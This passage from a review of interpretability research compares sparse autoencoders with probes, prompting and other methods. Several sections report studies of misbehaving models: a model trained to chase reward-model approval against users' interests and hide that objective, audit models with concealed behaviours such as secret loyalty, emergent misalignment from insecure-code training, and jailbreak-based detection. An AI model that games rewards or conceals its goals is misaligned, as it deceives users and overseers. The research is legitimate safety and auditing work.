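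Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, changed the labels instead. They matched SAE features to the tags that people had given their own posts on Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball", and chose a steering strength for each feature separately. For several of the forums, these features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well once they have the right label, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for any concept someone needs.

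Choosing which feature to steer with is still hard. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that reports what activates a feature and what the feature does to the output. Using these reports to select features improved steering results by 23.2% over no selection and by 30.5% over selection by output score. If both figures are right, selection by output score did slightly worse in this test than no selection. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that adding more top-ranked features didn't keep improving steering results under any ranking method it tried.

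Only the middle of the steering ranking has changed since January 2025. A well-chosen SAE feature can now compete with light retraining on some concepts, but prompting still does better than both.

### Detecting a known concept

The case against SAEs has held up better on detection. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 113 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had made the front page. They compared probes trained on SAE features with five kinds of probe trained directly on the activations. They expected SAEs to help when examples were few, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features is less able to fit noise.

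A new method can easily look good if researchers try many versions and report the best. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues trained several kinds of probe, picked the one that did best on validation data, and only then measured it on the test data. Adding SAE probes to the options made the results slightly worse when data was plentiful, and didn't improve them on average when data was scarce or unbalanced. With mislabelled data, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did no better.

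SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. One feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with a score of 0.99. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations of those sentences, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

Anthropic researchers had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that read every token of a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found that these SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last token on 19.6% of datasets. When they let the ordinary probes read every token too, the figure fell to 8.7%. They also compared eight SAE designs from 2023 and 2024. The newer designs did only slightly better, and the difference could be due to chance.

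Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the more practically important task of detecting whether a user wants help with something harmful. They trained on some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and tested on others. They also included prompts that only look harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text. A linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. Single SAE features did much worse. Probes using about 20 features fitted the training data but transferred less well to the new prompts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

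Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. On the new prompts, these did 0.048 worse than probes on the original activations, so the SAE was losing some of the relevant information. The team announced in March 2025 that it would give SAE research lower priority. It didn't conclude that SAEs were useless, but it said it no longer knew whether even a perfect SAE should do better on this task. The model might not treat "harmful intent" as one concept, in which case an SAE without a feature for it would be correct.

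### Finding the variables of an algorithm

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a task closer to explanation, in which the researcher must find which part of a network plays the role of a given variable in an algorithm. Interchange interventions test whether the part plays that role. For multiple-choice science questions, one such variable is the position of the right answer in the list. For addition, one is whether to carry a 1. If the researcher has found the part of the model that represents the carry, then copying its activations from 30 + 47, where there is no carry, into 17 + 25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

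The table gives the percentage of swaps that worked, averaged over layers. Distributed alignment search looks for new directions that fit the algorithm. The other two methods also use the algorithm as a guide, but can select only from existing neurons or SAE features.

| Variable and model | Alignment search | Neurons | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, Gemma-2-2B | 76 | 63 | 54 |
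| Answer position, Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 69 | 55 |
| Carried 1, Gemma-2-2B | 31 | 33 | 32 |
| Carried 1, Llama-3.1-8B | 54 | 47 | 38 |

The concept-first method did best where the algorithm fitted the model, and SAE features did no better than single neurons. Every method did badly on the carried 1, and even the best layer of Llama reached only 65%. This is probably because these models don't carry, at least not in a form these methods can find. Lindsey and colleagues found no carrying step in Claude 3.5 Haiku either. If the models don't carry, a low score is correct, and we should be suspicious of a method that scores 100%.

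This makes later progress on the benchmark hard to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports large improvements from methods that use non-linear functions to map activations onto variables. Sutter and colleagues had shown that such maps, if flexible enough, can make almost any algorithm appear to fit. In their experiment, unfamiliar names exposed the false matches. The benchmark has some protection because its private test for one task uses names that don't appear in the public data.

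### Why a winning method may explain nothing

The word-counting method in *AxBench* doesn't use the network at all, yet it detected concepts with a score of 0.914, far above the SAE features chosen by their descriptions and almost level with those chosen with labelled examples. It works because the passages themselves contain evidence of the concept. So when a probe scores 0.940 on the same passages, we can't tell from the score whether it detects something the network uses or the same clues from the text as they pass through the activations.

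Steering avoids this problem because it requires a change in the network's behaviour, but prompting did best on that task. A prompt changes the output, but we learn nothing from that about how the network produces it.

In *AxBench*, a method's score on detection was a poor guide to its score on steering. The linear probe came second at detection and was among the worst at steering. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose better SAE features, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 and steering fell slightly. ReFT-r1 did well on both because they had trained it for both. That is a good way to build a tool, but it means that success on both tests doesn't show that the network itself already used the direction ReFT-r1 learned.

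Losing doesn't prove that an explanation is bad either. The "living room" feature failed in French, but the network may really have a feature for the English phrase, separate from whatever it uses for the meaning. The SAE would then describe the network correctly and still lose, because the researchers wanted a concept that works in any language.

It would help to score methods against a network whose workings we already know. Mueller and colleagues did this for circuit-finding methods, using a small network trained to contain a particular circuit. The method they rank best overall, mostly because its circuits reproduce the behaviour of ordinary language models, scored 0.71 at picking out the right connections, where 0.5 is chance. Five other methods scored higher. One of them scored 0.78, although it had done much worse than the top-ranked method at reproducing the behaviour of GPT-2, Qwen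 and Gemma. This is only one artificial network, but it is a direct example of behavioural and explanatory faithfulness giving different rankings.

### When nobody knows what to look for

Everything so far assumes that someone can name the concept. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng et al., 2025) argues that this assumption explains most of the SAEs' bad results. If we know the concept, we can label examples and fit a direction to them, and an SAE trained without those labels has no obvious advantage. We can't label examples of a concept we don't know, but an SAE at least gives us a list of candidates to read through.

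The best-known test of this is an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a language model to do whatever it predicted would be rated highly by reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. It did this even when the result was worse for the user, for example by adding chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using SAEs, attempts to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which could only send the model messages, did not find it.

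The three successful teams had access to the training data as well as the model's internals, and that data contained documents about the reward models' flaws. In a follow-up, searching the data by meaning was a good substitute for the SAE. The game therefore shows that some kind of inside access helped, but not that access to the model's activations made the difference.

*AuditBench*, a larger comparison from 2026, gives less support to the model-first side. It contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours of 14 kinds, such as secret loyalty to a country, which the models don't reveal when asked. An AI investigator examined each model with different sets of tools. It did best with tools that use other language models to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation, without access to its internals. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but some tools that produced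 useful evidence when tested alone didn't improve the investigator's results, perhaps because it used them badly. The failure of one human team in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what auditors can achieve without access to internals.

OpenAI researchers had more success with a related problem. If developers train a language model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, it can start to behave badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Miles Wang and colleagues used an SAE to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after such training. One of the features that had become more active normally responded to text in the voice of morally dubious characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained models behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples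 also largely reversed the misalignment.

The researchers used an SAE to find the "toxic persona" direction without having to guess the concept beforehand, which is what Peng and colleagues would predict. But they already knew that something had gone wrong, which is enough to label good and bad responses. Anna Soligo and colleagues did so in the same month. They subtracted the average activations for one kind of response from those for the other, and the resulting direction also controlled the misbehaviour. The SAE's distinctive contribution was to suggest what the direction might mean.

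The same thing happened with faulty datasets. While preparing their study of harmful requests, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed the data, which presumably also improved the linear probe that later beat the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature for ungrammatical sentences that disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and the feature was often right. A panel of three language models classified about 25% of the labels as wrong. But the researchers found the same problem by looking at the sentences where ordinary logistic regression disagreed with the labels.

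Peng and colleagues are mostly right about known concepts, although the newer steering results are an exception for concepts that have a good feature. Their claim about unknown concepts needs a qualification. SAEs have helped people discover things, but simpler methods have often found the same things once somebody tried them. These methods still need a starting point, such as two sets of prompts, a suspicious behaviour or access to the training data. SAEs should have the clearest advantage without one, but a fair comparison is hard to run in that case because nobody knows the right answer.

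### Combining the two

If SAEs are better at suggesting concepts and labelled training is better at using them, it makes sense to use an SAE first and labelled training second. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this for image networks in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*. Concept bottleneck models usually get their concepts from an expert or a language model, but these researchers got theirs from an SAE trained on an existing network. GPT-4.1 named each SAE feature from example images, then marked whether the concept was present in about 1,000 images. A new layer then learned to predict those marks.

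Every model was limited to an average of about five concepts per decision to reduce the extra information that can leak through the scores. The table gives the percentage of images each model classified correctly under that limit.

| Source of the concepts | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features of a trained network | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Language model, with an object detector to label images | 69.1 | 64.6 | too expensive to run |
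| Language model, older method | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| No bottleneck | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |

On all three datasets, concepts taken from a network did better than concepts fixed in advance. One reason is that the language models sometimes suggested concepts that no photograph could show, such as "warm to the touch" for skin lesions.

De Santis and colleagues also repeated the bird experiment with random words in place of the concepts. With three to five concepts per decision, the SAE's concepts gave higher accuracy than the random words. With ten or more, accuracy was similar, so the concept names explained very little. Even with three to five concepts, the step from pixels to concepts and the original network's own decisions remain unexplained.

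Language models can also interpret SAE features. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) presents a system that proposes a description of a feature, writes prompts that should and shouldn't activate it, and revises the description if the results don't match. One feature had the description "knowledge and understanding expressions about technology and troubleshooting". After testing, the system changed this to informal French in discussions of technical problems.

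The system compared each original description with up to four revisions. If all five were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. A revision ranked first for 79% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first for 37% of features, more than chance would predict. The French example suggests that testing can correct a bad description, but these percentages don't show that it usually does.

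In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inserted a feature's direction into a language model's activations and trained the model to describe the feature without showing it the examples. In the best layer of their largest model, the new descriptions agreed with the existing ones for about half of the features not used in training. In a late layer of the smallest model, agreement was usually below 10%. The existing descriptions were based on the text that activates each feature, so even perfect agreement would reproduce any mistakes in them.

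### Should research start from the top?

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott drew a much stronger conclusion from the SAEs' poor results, that the search for mechanistic explanations is misguided. They argue that a large network is a complex system like the weather, which nobody forecasts by following molecules. A model's weights can fill terabytes, and reducing them to an explanation short enough for people to hold in mind, perhaps a paragraph, means leaving out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

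Hendrycks and Hiscott also cite problems with earlier results. Pictures of what makes a neuron respond were often hard to interpret, and some maps of the important pixels in an image barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network. In a study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights, researchers took months to find components involved in one task, and those components worked less well when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns across many neurons, as in representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. In practice, this usually means choosing a concept such as honesty and finding a direction for it, so their proposal is concept-first as well as large-scale.

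The argument about length applies to explaining a whole model at once. Someone who wants to know why a model wrote one particular answer may need a much shorter explanation. Doctors can trace sickle-cell disease to a change in one amino acid, even though nobody can explain a human body atom by atom. The point about unusual cases also counts against the concept-first approach, because a single direction for honesty leaves out much more than a circuit does. Gross and colleagues learned by studying weights that their number-comparing transformers are unreliable on a few rare inputs.

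The track record is more worrying, though it partly reflects other methods, such as the maps of important pixels that Olah wanted to distinguish from his own work. The head-to-head results don't clearly favour representation engineering either. *AxBench* included a version of its original method for finding directions, which scored 0.712 for detection and 0.127 for steering, compared with 0.695 and 0.165 for the SAEs. The test paired examples at random instead of using carefully matched prompts, which may have disadvantaged the method.

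Some mechanistic researchers have moved partway towards Hendrycks and Hiscott's position. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains why their team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They now choose a practical safety problem, try the simplest method first, and measure progress on a task that doesn't depend on any theory of what features are. They still use their tools for looking inside models when that helps.

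Others have kept the goal. In the same month, Leo Gao of OpenAI replied to the general pessimism. His *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding simpler circuits and testing them more rigorously. One of his examples is his team's work on language models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which makes their circuits much smaller. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues lists the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six directions for the field.

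The two programmes would judge the same result differently. A pragmatic team that wants to catch harmful requests would count a linear probe that scores 0.999 as a success, largely regardless of whether the model itself uses the direction the probe found. An ambitious team wants to know whether the model uses that direction, which the probe's score doesn't show.
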